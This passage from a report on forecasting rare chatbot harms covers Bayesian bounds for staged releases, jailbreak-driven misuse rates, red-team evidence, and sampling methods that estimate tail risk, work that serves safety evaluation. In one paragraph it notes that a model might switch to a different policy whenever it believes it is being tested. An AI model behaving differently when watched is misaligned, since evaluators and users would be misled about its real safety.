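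A safety claim can instead cover a limited period of the system's life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new type of aircraft. At first, the regulator needs confidence in only about six months of flights by a small fleet. If those go well, the record supports the next six months with a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues propose a similar approach for driverless cars, using conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much more driving each safe period justifies.

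In the chatbot example, 300,000 clean turns and the same 70% prior belief guarantee at least a 96% chance that the same system will complete its next 30,000 turns without severe harm. For the next 300,000 turns, the guarantee is only 67% (own arithmetic). A developer that widened access tenfold could therefore turn a good monthly forecast into a poor one without changing the system. The critic's worst prior also changes with the question. For the 30,000-turn forecast, it places the remaining 30% of belief at a rate of about 5 in 1,000,000, instead of just above 1 in 100,000. Keeping the earlier prior would make the forecast too optimistic, a mistake Zhao and colleagues warn about.

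This approach suits a staged release because each stage can rely on the new model's own record. But real users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. For a harm that could kill many people, even a 4% chance of one occurrence in the next stage would be far too high.

### When someone is trying to cause the harm

A clean record goes out of date faster when the harm is deliberate, because attackers study a chatbot's safeguards and change their methods. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that adversaries may adapt to a model in ways their forecasts don't cover.

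The rate of severe misuse is roughly the share of turns in which someone attempts it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100,000 of the old chatbot's turns was a serious attempt and 1 attempt in 100 would succeed. The rate would be 1 in 10 million, and there would be a 97% chance of seeing no successful misuse in 300,000 turns. Now suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and attempts rise tenfold because the new model is more capable and so more useful to attackers. The rate would become 1 in 20,000, or 500 times as high (own arithmetic). The old record would still be an accurate measure of how often less skilled and less motivated people succeeded.

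The old model may also have had a clean record because it couldn't do what attackers wanted. If it knew too little to help with a weapon, its safeguards were never tested by a request it could have fulfilled. A more capable successor could have better safeguards and still be more dangerous. The developer should try to work out from the old conversations whether the model refused serious requests or tried to help and failed. Only refusals are evidence that the safeguards worked, and even that evidence may not carry over to a new model or a new attack.

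For deliberate misuse, a few attempts by skilled testers may provide more evidence than a long record of ordinary use. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, a planned series of attacks by testers, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (own arithmetic). Testers should therefore report how often their attacks work on models already thought to be safe, although this rate is difficult to establish.

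Kaur points out that if a model switches to one policy whenever it thinks someone is testing it, more tests of that kind may mostly repeat the same information. A record from real use avoids some of this problem, but it can't rule out misbehavior that occurs only in a situation the model has not yet faced, such as having access to an important system.

### Estimating rare failures from the new model's own replies

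Developers can avoid some of this reliance on evidence from earlier models and other deployments by studying the new model's replies more closely. Most tests record only whether one reply to each prompt was harmful. But a prompt that gets a safe reply in a test might get a harmful one in 1 of 10,000 attempts, and a popular chatbot receives far more attempts than that.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Testing a single reply per request would therefore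 have missed most of the requests that can draw a harmful reply.

Sampling 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction that makes refusal less likely. They sample replies from this version, then correct for the fact that it produces harmful replies too often:

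estimated harm probability = average of [harmful (1) or not (0) × reply's probability under the real model / reply's probability under the unsafe version]

For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The real model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In 500 samples, the unsafe version would give about 250 harmful replies, while the real model would have a 5% chance of giving at least one (own arithmetic). In practice, the correction varies between replies, which makes the estimate less precise. Angell and colleagues still matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

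They also found that rewording a request without attempting a jailbreak could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. A developer therefore can't treat one wording of a dangerous request as representative of the rest.

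Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, address the next step, which is to forecast the worst requests in a large deployment from a small test. Their method works as follows:

1. They estimate each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
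3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. They extend the line to estimate, for example, the worst request among 90,000.

The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (calculated here from their logarithmic error), so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because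 this took little computation, although a real attacker could use many other answers.

A factor of ten is a large error for common harms, but it may be acceptable for a harm when a clean record of 300,000 turns puts almost no limit on the estimate of how often it occurs. The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test requests, so they account for more requests but not for new users or attackers who have adapted.

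A developer could apply these methods to replayed conversations, estimating the probability of a severe reply at each turn instead of generating one reply. This might detect risks rarer than one in about 200,000 messages, which is replay's limit. But 500 samples for each of 300,000 old turns would require 150 million replies (own arithmetic), so the developer would have to focus on the turns that looked most dangerous. Angell and colleagues tested only short exchanges with models that don't reason before answering, and they list realistic everyday requests as future work.
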